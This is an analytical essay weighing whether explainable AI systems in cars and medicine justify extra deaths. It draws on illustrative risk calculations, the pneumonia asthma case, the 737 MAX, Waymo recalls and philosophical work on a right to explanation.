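No crash record is long enough to measure the risk of rare disasters, so regulators need another source of evidence, and an explainable design may provide one. An engineer can combine this evidence with the crash record using Bayesian inference. She starts with a prior, the probability she gives a claim before seeing new evidence. She then raises or lowers that probability according to how much more or less likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

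Suppose engineers think there is a 30% chance that a new driving system contains a hidden fault, and that the fault, if it exists, has a 10% chance of causing the disaster each year. The yearly chance of a disaster is then 3%. If the system is explainable, they can study how it makes decisions. Say this would reveal an existing fault nine times in ten and would never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls from 30% to

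(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) = 4.1%

The yearly chance of a disaster is now 0.4%, which is 2.6 percentage points lower than for an opaque system that nobody could inspect. This reduction saves nearly eight lives a year on average, more than making up for the six. The engineers would have to watch the fleet for about 22 years without a disaster to learn as much from the crash record alone.

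The benefit mostly disappears if the explanations are unfaithful. Suppose they omit the faulty part of the system so often that the engineers would find the fault only two times in ten. Finding nothing then lowers the chance of a fault only from 30% to 25.5%, which saves just over one life a year. If the engineers still believe they would have found the fault nine times in ten, they will estimate the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.4% when it is more than 2.5%, and they may install the system in more cars as a result.

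These probabilities are invented, and a real regulator would find it hard to justify any of them. Littlewood and Strigini show how much the conclusion depends on the prior. An engineer can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has even odds of running for a million hours only if they believed almost as much before the test. One of Zhao's co-authors makes the same point about cars in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion between safety engineers in December 2025. He still thinks using a prior is reasonable, because nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions first.

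In a method proposed by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only what she can defend, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below a certain level. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement but leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. This stops her from adding unjustified optimism by choosing a prior for its mathematical convenience. It doesn't help if the 80% itself is wrong, for example because it rests on an unfaithful explanation.

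They also point out that driverless cars often have separate safety systems, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong. Engineers can keep these simple and check them with conventional methods, even if a neural network does the driving. Part of an opaque car's design can therefore be well understood, which makes it harder for the explainable car to gain the two percentage points it needs.

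### The case for caution, and the reply

A cautious lawmaker could argue that six deaths a year is a limited loss, whereas nobody knows how many people an undiscovered fault might kill. Neither testing nor a good record can rule out such a fault. In *Design for Validation*, the NASA researchers Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design life-critical systems so that they can be analysed, with few enough interacting parts to model accurately. If a company chooses a design that nobody can analyse, it seems fair to make the company prove that the design is safe. This argument is strongest for a new model that will drive a large share of a country's cars, because its record is short and one fault could affect many people.

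Explainable systems have unknown failures too. The limits from 1993 were about ordinary software, whose programmers could read every line. Littlewood and Strigini thought that simple designs and small changes to trusted designs justified more confidence, but they could not measure how much more. If both cars have a 3% yearly chance of a disaster that kills 300 people, that risk adds an average of nine deaths a year for each car. Because the increase is the same for both, the explainable car still kills six more people. The risk of unknown failures supports a mandate only if understanding a system makes disasters less likely, and by enough to offset those extra deaths.

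A mandate could increase the danger. If only one company made a good explainable system, that system might end up in nearly every car, and a single fault could then affect all of them. Allowing several designs would limit the damage somewhat, but different designs tend to fail in the same difficult situations.

Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. Kalra and Paddock warn that if a test fails to detect a real improvement, regulators may delay a safer car and leave people exposed to the risks of human driving. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion, and the study compared early and late deployment rather than opaque and explainable cars. But the people a safer car would have saved matter as much as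 the victims of a disaster, even though nobody can identify who they are.

A lack of proof that a system is safe isn't evidence that it is dangerous. Strigini (2025) notes that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe, even though regulators have had to approve aircraft software without enough testing to show that it meets its reliability targets.

The reply seems stronger when the extra deaths are well established and the disaster is only a possibility. The cautious argument would be much stronger if engineers could name a particular fault, such as every car misreading the same new road sign, and show that inspecting the explainable system reveals it while testing the opaque one does not. Without such evidence, lawmakers must make a political choice about which risks people should accept. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that it is better to make such a choice openly than to claim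 that the technical evidence proves more than it can. They were thinking of people who want to approve a system, but the same applies to people who want to ban one.

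## When does understanding a failure repay the extra harm?

So far, the death rates in the driving example have been fixed, but manufacturers can lower them by repairing their cars. If engineers can find out why the explainable car crashes, they may be able to fix it faster, and a lawmaker could accept the six extra deaths in the first year in exchange for a safer car later. Whether that trade is justified depends on how much faster the repairs come and how long the cars stay in use.

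### Five years to break even

Suppose both fleets keep driving 10 billion kilometres a year. Deaths from the explainable car fall by 15% a year because engineers can trace its crashes, while deaths from the opaque car fall by 5% a year through retraining.

| Year | Explainable car | Opaque car | Extra deaths that year | Extra deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 28.5 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
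| 3 | 26.0 | 27.1 | −1.1 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 22.1 | 25.7 | −3.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 18.8 | 24.4 | −5.6 | −2.2 |

The explainable car becomes the safer one in the third year. By then the mandate has caused about eight extra deaths, and the lives it saves don't offset these until the fifth year. After ten years it has saved 48 lives overall.

If the opaque car also improves by 15% a year, the gap between the cars shrinks, but the explainable car never becomes the safer one. The mandate then causes 32 extra deaths in ten years, and the total approaches 40 in the long run.

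The table below varies the assumptions. The opaque car always starts at 30 deaths a year.

| Explainable car's deaths in year 1 | Its yearly fall | Opaque car's yearly fall | Mandate breaks even | Deaths after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 15% | 5% | Year 5 | 48 fewer |
| 33 | 15% | 5% | Year 3 | 64 fewer |
| 60 | 15% | 5% | Year 20 | 80 more |
| 36 | 10% | 5% | Year 9 | 6 fewer |
| 36 | 15% | 10% | Year 10 | 3 fewer |
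| 36 | 15% | 15% | Never | 32 more |

The mandate can eventually save lives overall only if the explainable car's long-run total of deaths is lower than the opaque car's. If deaths keep falling by the same percentage every year forever, the total is the first year's deaths divided by that percentage, which gives 36 ÷ 0.15 = 240 for the explainable car and 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600 for the opaque one. Because the explainable car starts with 20% more deaths, its yearly fall has to be more than 20% larger than the opaque car's, so it must exceed 6% if the opaque car's is 5%. But at 7%, the explainable car would take 24 years to make up for its extra early deaths, and few driving systems will stay in use that long.

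If manufacturers replaced both systems with new designs every four years, and the explainable design started 20% worse each time, the mandate would cause more than three extra deaths per generation and never make up for them. Growth in driving would favor the mandate, because more of the distance would be driven in the later years. If both fleets doubled their distance every year, the mandate would break even in the fourth year instead of the fifth.

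Assuming steady yearly percentages probably overstates how much the explainable car would improve. Engineers tend to find the common faults first, so its progress may slow. If its yearly improvement dropped to 5% after the third year, the mandate would not break even until the twelfth.

The lives lost early are also more certain than the lives saved later. If the crash records are long enough, a legislature that passes the mandate knows the starting gap in safety, but it has to guess how fast repairs will make each car safer. It could repeal the law if repairs helped less than expected. If both cars turned out to improve by 5% a year, repeal after two years would limit the loss to about 12 lives. Nobody has measured these rates for two comparable driving systems, so the best evidence comes from particular failures that people managed to explain.

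### The asthma rule

The pneumonia study that Alex London had to answer is the clearest example of a readable model exposing a dangerous fault. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. They chose logistic regression even though, on one set of records, it rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 77% of the time, against 86% for a neural network.

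The researchers had also trained a system that wrote its own rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The network had presumably learned the same thing from the same records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains that the researchers knew several ways to repair this, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually prompt care, the network might have learned to send them home.

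Logistic regression had learned that asthma lowers risk too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one number.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They used GA²M, which, like the explainable boosting machine, adds up curves and surfaces. The table shows how often each model ranked a patient who died above one who survived.

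| Model | Correct rankings | Readable |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | Yes |
| Random forest | 84.6% | No |
| Boosted trees | 84.9% | No |
| Curves only | 85.4% | Yes |
| GA²M | 85.8% | Yes |
| 1990s neural network | About 86% | No |

By then, a readable model was almost as accurate as an unreadable one. GA²M found the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more intensive treatment. The researchers in the 1990s had not recognised either problem.

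Testing on past records couldn't have revealed these faults, since the low predicted risks were correct given the care those patients got. Repairing the model would probably have lowered its test score slightly. Caruana notes in his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that the unrepaired model would still suit a health insurer, but not a doctor deciding on treatment.

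Understanding the fault did not reveal the correct risk for asthma patients, however. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the records can't show how large the increase should be, because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues also warn that their curves show correlations. If researchers remove an input and retrain the model, the remaining curves may change, so a related input such as wheezing could bring back part of the error.

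A readable model also reveals only its own faults. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers later believed the old network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower risk. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-writing system had no rules about either.

Even so, this was an excellent bargain, because the researchers found the asthma problem before any patient relied on the network.

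### What investigators could trace in the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what tracing the mechanism of a fatal failure can achieve. Two of these aeroplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS, a program Boeing had added to improve the aeroplane's handling, reacted as if the nose were too high and repeatedly pushed it down.

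The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) separated the failure into numbered safety issues in its final review. Three concerned MCAS alone, and Boeing had to change the software to address each one.

| Fault in MCAS | Change |
|---|---|
| It relied on one angle sensor | It compares both sensors |
| It could reset and push the nose down again and again | It pushes once for each time the angle gets too high |
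| Its pushes could add up to more than the pilots could counter | The pilots can always overcome it by pulling back |

The review covered three other design issues and one maintenance issue, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document. A separate panel also examined the redesign and published its conclusions in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020).

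Because engineers knew how MCAS used its sensor data, they could change it so that it no longer relied on a single sensor, which protects against false readings that nobody has seen yet. If an opaque learned controller had caused the two crashes instead, they could have added both flights to its training data, but two examples would be very little to learn from, and a sensor might fail differently next time.

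Engineers could do part of this investigation without readable software. The flight recorders held the false sensor readings, so an investigator could feed those readings to an opaque controller in a simulator and watch the simulated plane dive. Readable software helps more with the next step, showing that the repair also works for other readings.

Other parts of the case weaken the argument for explainability. MCAS was ordinary software, and before the first crash engineers could have traced every step from one bad sensor to a dive. Boeing built it and the FAA approved it anyway. The second aeroplane crashed because Boeing had not yet installed a fix, even though investigators already had evidence of MCAS's role in the first crash. Grounding the fleet stopped the deaths at first, and that required no understanding of the software. The review then took 20 months, according to Aerospace Manufacturing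 and Design's *FAA approves Boeing 737 MAX return to service*.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks of machine learning

Aviation authorities want to keep this ability to trace failures as machine learning enters aircraft. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. It applies to both supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

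The work builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which distinguishes two groups that need explanations. Pilots and other users need information in time to act on it. Engineers, authorities and accident investigators need to know how the system produced its results, both while they assess it and after something goes wrong.

In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand what a system is meant to do and what its limits are. It also lists AI assurance, which is evidence that the system works safely and reliably in its intended conditions. That evidence includes tests, monitoring in use and checks on the training data.

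EASA makes these demands partly in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the Act brings into aviation through the sector's own rules, much as it does for cars. The other reason is that aviation engineers traditionally trace each requirement to the part of the program that meets it, and a neural network has no such part. According to the paper, the network's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it, so an authority has to examine those as well.

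These requirements don't ban neural networks. A developer could probably meet them with documents, test results and explanations suited to each user, though a demanding official might want more. EASA also expects its proposal to maintain the current level of safety, so the proposal gives no support to a rule that would accept more accidents in exchange for explanations. These systems also have a person who acts on their output. A driverless taxi has no such person, so only the part about engineers and investigators applies to it.

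### A recall for school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights. The taxis stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the fault in a filing to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In mid-September, Waymo had widely installed a release with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. With this method, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and moved the car out of the way.

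The repair took less than two months:

- On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past it.
- In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the conflict between the two features.
- On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars.
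- On 10 December, it filed the recall.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault. The whole fleet got the repair in 12 days, but the fault had spread through the fleet the same way.

This is evidence that engineers can sometimes trace a failure in a modern driving system without an explainability mandate. They could apparently see that the software had classed the car as blocking the bus, an intermediate result that an end-to-end system might not have. The filing doesn't explain why the new prediction method made that mistake.

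It is much less clear that the repair worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations that autumn. In a letter to Waymo, published by NHTSA, the district complained that five of them came after Waymo had told it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. But School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January.

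One of the January violations had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant, who answered "No" when asked whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The car then drove on. Counting violations therefore can't establish whether the original repair failed, because human error or another fault may cause the same behaviour.

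In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars to find out whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026)). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and the police don't cite every violation.

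### Driving into roadworks

Another Waymo repair was less successful. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The software needs new priorities if the car detects the cones but swerves to avoid a truck, and better perception if it doesn't recognise the cones. Waymo changed both the priorities and the perception, programmed the cars to slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and finished updating 3,871 cars by 29 June.

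In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones. The department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. At the end of the month, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice, once because they had entered closed freeway lanes and once because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

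The school-bus fault came from two features interfering with each other, and engineers could remove that conflict directly. Construction zones vary widely, so a repair that works for one layout of cones may fail for the next. A more readable system might have helped engineers separate the two causes, but it would still have had to recognise construction zones it had never encountered.

### When a repair is worth the wait

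These cases suggest how to estimate what an explanation is worth. Suppose a fault would go on killing d people a year across a fleet. Let f be the chance that the explanation is faithful enough to lead engineers to the real cause, and c the share of those deaths that their repair prevents once every car has it. Let r be the chance that retraining alone would have removed the fault. The explanation then saves, on average,

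d × f × c × (1 − r)

lives a year. If a fault kills 10 people a year, f is 0.8, c is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the explanation saves 3.6 lives a year. This happens to be what the running example requires in its first year, since tracing crashes adds 10 percentage points to the yearly fall from 36 deaths. One such repair would reduce the gap between the cars from 6.0 deaths a year to 2.4 but wouldn't close it. The engineers have to keep finding faults of nearly this size every year.

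If retraining had only a 10% chance of removing the same fault, the explanation would save 6.5 lives a year, slightly more than the whole gap.

Because the formula multiplies these quantities, a very low value for any of them makes the explanation nearly worthless, however good the others are.

**The explanation has to be faithful.** The curve for asthma was part of the model that made the prediction, so anyone who read the curve saw the real fault. Engineers who rely on a post hoc explanation may fix the wrong cause and believe they have solved the problem while the deaths continue.

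**The fault has to recur.** Every new patient with asthma would have faced the same danger. But if a car crashes because a mattress falls off a truck just as the sun blinds its cameras, even a perfect explanation may prevent almost no future harm, because that combination may never happen again.

**The repair has to carry over to the other copies.** This is usually easy with software, as Waymo's 12-day update shows, and much easier than retraining thousands of human drivers. But identical copies drive in different places, and the repairs for construction zones did not work in all of those places.

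**Retraining alone must be unlikely to fix the fault.** This condition counts against a mandate most often. Retraining works well on faults that are common and show up as errors in the data. Waymo noticed the school-bus problem because the number of events rose, and training on more examples of stopped buses might have fixed it even if nobody had found the cause. Retraining on the pneumonia records would have strengthened the asthma rule, because the rule fit the records. Investigators of the 737 MAX had only two crashes to learn from, and waiting for more would have been unacceptable.

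So understanding matters most for faults that can't be detected from the data and faults so deadly that engineers can't wait for many examples. Ordinary crashes cause most of the deaths in the driving example, and retraining seems more likely to prevent those. A repair advantage of 15% against 5% is therefore possible, but would need good evidence.

### Learning from test cars instead

A manufacturer might get these benefits without putting the explainable system in every car. Suppose it uses the system only in test cars that drive 100 million kilometres a year, 1% of the fleet's distance. At 3.6 deaths per billion kilometres instead of 3.0, the test cars would cause 0.06 extra deaths a year, or about one every 17 years. Trained safety drivers could reduce that further.

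Engineers would then apply what they learned to the opaque cars. If this made deaths from those cars fall by 10% a year instead of 5%, they would kill about 195 people in ten years, compared with 193 if a mandate put the explainable system in every car. If deaths fell by 12% a year, the opaque cars would kill about 180, and the mandate would be clearly worse.

A small test fleet would encounter few rare failures. A fault that kills someone once in a billion kilometres would turn up in the test cars about once in ten years. The manufacturer could instead record dangerous moments across the whole fleet and replay them on the explainable system. But that would show how the explainable system handles those moments, not necessarily how the opaque one failed.

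How much one system's failure can teach us about another depends on where the fault comes from. The asthma rule came from the records, so the researchers could reasonably infer that a network trained on the same records had learned it too. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a new prediction method interfering with an old feature. A test car without those two parts would have waited behind the bus, so its engineers would have learned nothing about why the other cars drove on.

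## Can people be owed an explanation even at a cost in lives?

Suppose engineers repair both cars equally fast, neither fleet has a disaster, and the explainable car goes on killing six more people a year than the other. A lawmaker could still defend a mandate by arguing that people have a right to reasons for what machines do to them, even if the reasons prevent no harm. Philosophers have made a good case for such a right, but mainly for decisions by institutions such as welfare offices, employers and lenders. Their case gives much less support to a law requiring the more dangerous car.

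### Knowing the rules you live under

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. He can't obey the rules because he doesn't know them, and he can't contest the case because he doesn't know what it is. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, says he lacks "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes. Her argument goes like this:

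1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with powerful institutions that they can't realistically avoid.
2. Institutions threaten this interest when they make decisions that people can't understand, with or without computers.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.
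5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

The third premise needs defending, because evidence of unfairness might seem to be enough. Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. Each employer used a personality test, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, so they need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant before they can object to it.

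Such an explanation doesn't have to cover a system's inner workings. Vredenburgh wants institutions to outline the rule, the reasons for it, and what people can generally do to satisfy it. The Australian government used an algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would seem to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, so she might get a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to. When campaigners publicised the method, people could contest their debts without knowing how the software had processed their own case.

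Vredenburgh thinks ruling out complex procedures everywhere would sacrifice too much, so she would let many institutions keep a complex algorithm and explain it with simpler rules. Where simpler rules can't explain it, she would rule out an opaque procedure if it distributes serious harms or entitlements and people can't learn how to comply with it.

The fourth premise is the one that matters for cars. The burdens she considers are mostly paperwork, expert advisers and lost accuracy, and she may well be right that these are tolerable. But a person whom the less safe car would kill has a very strong reason to reject the arrangement. Her argument therefore can't simply be extended from decisions about benefits to car braking, because a mandate that would kill people would probably fail her own test.

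### Outcomes and procedures

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, separates reasons based on outcomes from reasons based on fair procedure. Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues about outcomes as follows:

1. What matters is the quality of the final decisions, not the accuracy of the AI.
2. People often misjudge when to follow an AI they don't understand, and they have trouble correcting its mistakes.
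3. An accurate opaque system can therefore lead to worse decisions than a less accurate system that people understand.

In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort with the more accurate one. These results show that people can fail to benefit from an AI's accuracy, but not that an interpretable system would have helped. In a third, more relevant experiment, people solving puzzles relied less on a chatbot that explained its answers than on one that gave only answers, which protected them when the chatbot got worse.

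Buijsman accepts that there is no objection based on outcomes to an opaque system that still leads to better results. This applies to the driving example, since the six extra deaths are an outcome.

His procedural argument draws on several other philosophers, including Vredenburgh and Seth Lazar, who thinks explanations are necessary to make the power of AI systems democratically legitimate. It can be stated in four steps:

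1. People should be able to shape their own lives and challenge those who have power over them.
2. They can't do this if nobody can explain important decisions about them.
3. This matters even when an explanation would not change the outcomes.
4. Important decisions therefore need explanations.

Trials illustrate the third step. A court should let defendants present evidence even if it would have reached the right verdict without hearing them. But this shows only that procedure matters when outcomes are equal. Someone could accept all four steps and still think no explanation is worth a life.

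Buijsman mostly avoids the trade-off by requiring an explanation of the final decision, not of every tool that contributed to it. He would keep opaque AI out of roles where a person merely checks its decisions, but allow it in others:

- A hospital system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors then explain the diagnosis from the test results.
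- In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI read each scan independently, and either could refer the woman for more tests.
- A health insurer's AI automatically pays claims that score highly. An employee examines the rest without the AI's help, so a person can explain every refusal.

In each of these sensible designs, the AI can make the service better or faster while a person remains able to explain a harmful decision. A similar role is hard to find for a network that drives a car, because its output is the decision to brake or steer.

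### Do the reasons have to come from the machine?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also thinks that explanations are needed for decisions rather than for systems. A bank should explain why it refused a loan, but a weather forecast can be useful without an explanation. Robbins then argues that an explanation only helps if somebody knows which considerations are acceptable. But then a programmer could write them into an ordinary program, and machine learning would be unnecessary. Robbins concludes that machine learning shouldn't make any decision that requires an explanation.

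This last step needs more support. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, points out that we can recognise a good driver, and judge whether she had good reasons for a manoeuvre, without being able to write down rules for driving. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers could see that asthma shouldn't lower a patient's risk, but they still needed data to build the rest of the model.

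Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, doubts that most of the purposes people give for interpretability require it. As Buijsman summarises her view, a record of reliability can justify believing a system's output, and researchers can detect discrimination by comparing results for different groups. This is a strong objection to a mandate meant only to prevent discrimination, but a weaker one when someone wants to contest a single decision. If a benefits system is right 97% of the time, a rejected claimant still doesn't know whether hers is one of the wrong decisions, and the figure won't help her prove that it is.

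Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. If Taylor is right, a strict right to explanation would effectively ban many of these systems, and its supporters would have to justify the harm caused by their replacements.

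### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

Human drivers and doctors often can't explain their decisions accurately either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that we demand too much of machines because we overestimate how well we understand people. A loan officer may prefer a well-dressed applicant without realising it and then give a different reason. We understand little of how the brain produces decisions, yet we accept a few sentences about someone's beliefs and aims as an explanation. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, we accept that reason without asking what happened in her brain.

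"Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" supports a right to explanation, but argues that machines should have to give only the sort of practical reasons that people give. It objects to the House of Lords AI committee's willingness to sacrifice accuracy for transparency, because that would hold machines to a standard that human experts don't meet and could keep deep learning out of the fields that might gain most from it.

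Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. In the language of practical reasons, its software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description leaves out the most important fact, that the design relied on one sensor. Engineers can examine and change a program far more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for how it behaves.

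They also doubt that every network has practical reasons for its outputs. A network might recognise dogs by a complicated combination of pixel values that doesn't correspond to any belief a person could state. A post hoc explanation might not accurately describe how the network reached its output.

This is a good argument for demanding more information from a car's manufacturer than from a human driver. However, Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, and they don't argue that transparency is worth extra deaths. They acknowledge that the standard could prevent the use of powerful opaque systems where these might lead to a breakthrough.

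The double-standards debate is about whether machines should have to be more explainable than people, but lawmakers considering a mandate are choosing between two machines. An explainable car is just as useful to a crash investigator even if human drivers can't fully explain their own decisions. We also can't infer how many lives an inspection is worth from the fact that machines can be inspected.

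### A benefit, a scan and a crash

The right to an explanation is strongest for someone the state has refused a benefit. She can't apply to another provider, and she may need the money for rent. When Indiana automated its welfare system, the state refused people benefits for "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that agencies should explain decisions to the same standard when AI contributes to them as when humans make them alone, so that the agencies remain fully responsible.

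Even here, people could die if a less accurate system wrongly left them without food or heating. But explanations can make up for some of the lost accuracy by helping people appeal. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 200 people and a readable one wrongly refuses 300. If half of the 300 can use the explanation to win an appeal, but only a tenth of the 200 can win without an explanation, the readable system leaves 150 people wrongly refused and the opaque one leaves 180.

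A patient with a suspicious scan needs an explanation too, because she has to decide whether to have a biopsy or an operation. Her doctor should explain what the tests found, how often they are wrong and what the alternatives are. The doctor can usually do this without explaining how the network works. The patient isn't trying to follow a rule, and she can't change her scan by behaving differently, so most of Vredenburgh's reasons why people are owed explanations don't apply to her.

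In the earlier screening example, using the interpretable model instead of the best opaque one raised each person's risk of death by 1 in 500. It would be strange to impose that risk on patients in order to respect their control over their own lives.

It is too late for a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car to contest its decision, but if she dies, her family may want to know what happened, who was responsible and whether it could happen again. Their claim to answers matters even if the answers save nobody, because refusing them would treat her death as a mere statistic. Without an interpretable network, the company can still provide much of what the family needs by releasing the recordings, describing the tests the car passed, identifying who approved it and accepting responsibility. But it may not be able to say why the network failed to brake. A mandate for explainable cars could give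 that answer to the families of the 36 people killed each year, but the opaque car would kill 30 people a year instead of 36.

### Who bears the extra risk?

Society sometimes accepts deaths for the sake of fair procedure. Because criminal courts require strong proof, they acquit some dangerous people, and a few of them go on to kill. Their victims never consented to this. So a duty to some people can justify more deaths among others.

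But a court is about to punish a particular person, and the procedure protects her from a grave injustice. A car manufacturer isn't accusing the pedestrian of anything, and an explanation after the crash can't protect her. The pedestrian's claim to an explanation is real but much weaker than a defendant's claim to a fair trial.

A defender of the mandate could reply that the risk to each person is tiny. If 20 million people share the roads, six extra deaths add about 1 in 3.3 million to each person's yearly risk. Many people accept larger risks for a small convenience, so they might accept this one so that victims' families get an explanation.

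This seems to me the best argument for the mandate on grounds other than safety, but the benefit is just as thinly spread.

Each person's chance of dying in a crash that the mandate would explain is 36 in 20 million, and the mandate would cause one extra death for every six it explains. Injured people would get explanations too, but counting them does not improve the ratio. At the injury rates used earlier, the explainable cars would injure 3,600 people a year and the opaque ones 3,000, so the mandate would also cause one extra injury for every six it explains.

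Sharing the risk equally is also unrealistic. People who walk or cycle beside busy roads face more of the danger from other people's cars, and they cannot opt out.

### Letting people choose

Consent makes a big difference when the person who wants the explanation also bears the risk. An adult can refuse an operation that would probably save her, so she should generally be able to choose an interpretable diagnostic system that misses more tumours. The hospital would have to tell her the difference in deaths, not just in accuracy, and it might reasonably decline to offer both systems if paying for both meant treating fewer patients. An unconscious patient can't choose, so the safer system seems the right default for her.

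A passenger's choice affects other people. Suppose two of the six extra people killed are pedestrians and the other four are passengers who knowingly chose the explainable car. The passengers' consent covers their own deaths, but it can't by itself justify the extra risk to pedestrians. That alone doesn't require the law to forbid the choice, since people may already buy cars that are somewhat more dangerous to others.

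Freedom to choose is a weak reason to require the more explainable system, because the requirement would take the safer one away from patients and passengers who would rather have it.

### What the public prefers

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues asked 2,475 people across seven studies about this trade-off and related questions.

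| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 170 Americans | How important is explainability in 20 uses of AI? | Median of 4 out of 5 |
| 258 Americans, representative sample | Same, with "understandable" AI | Average of 3.70 |
| 246 Britons, representative sample | Same | Average of 3.68 |
| 84 Americans | Does importance depend on the stakes and on scarcity? | Higher for high stakes and scarce resources |
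| 261 Americans, representative sample | How important is it for systems that are 60% to 90% accurate? | At least 3.72 at every level |
| 112 Americans | Accuracy or explainability? | Accuracy, on average |
| 1,344 Americans, representative sample | Same | Accuracy, on average |

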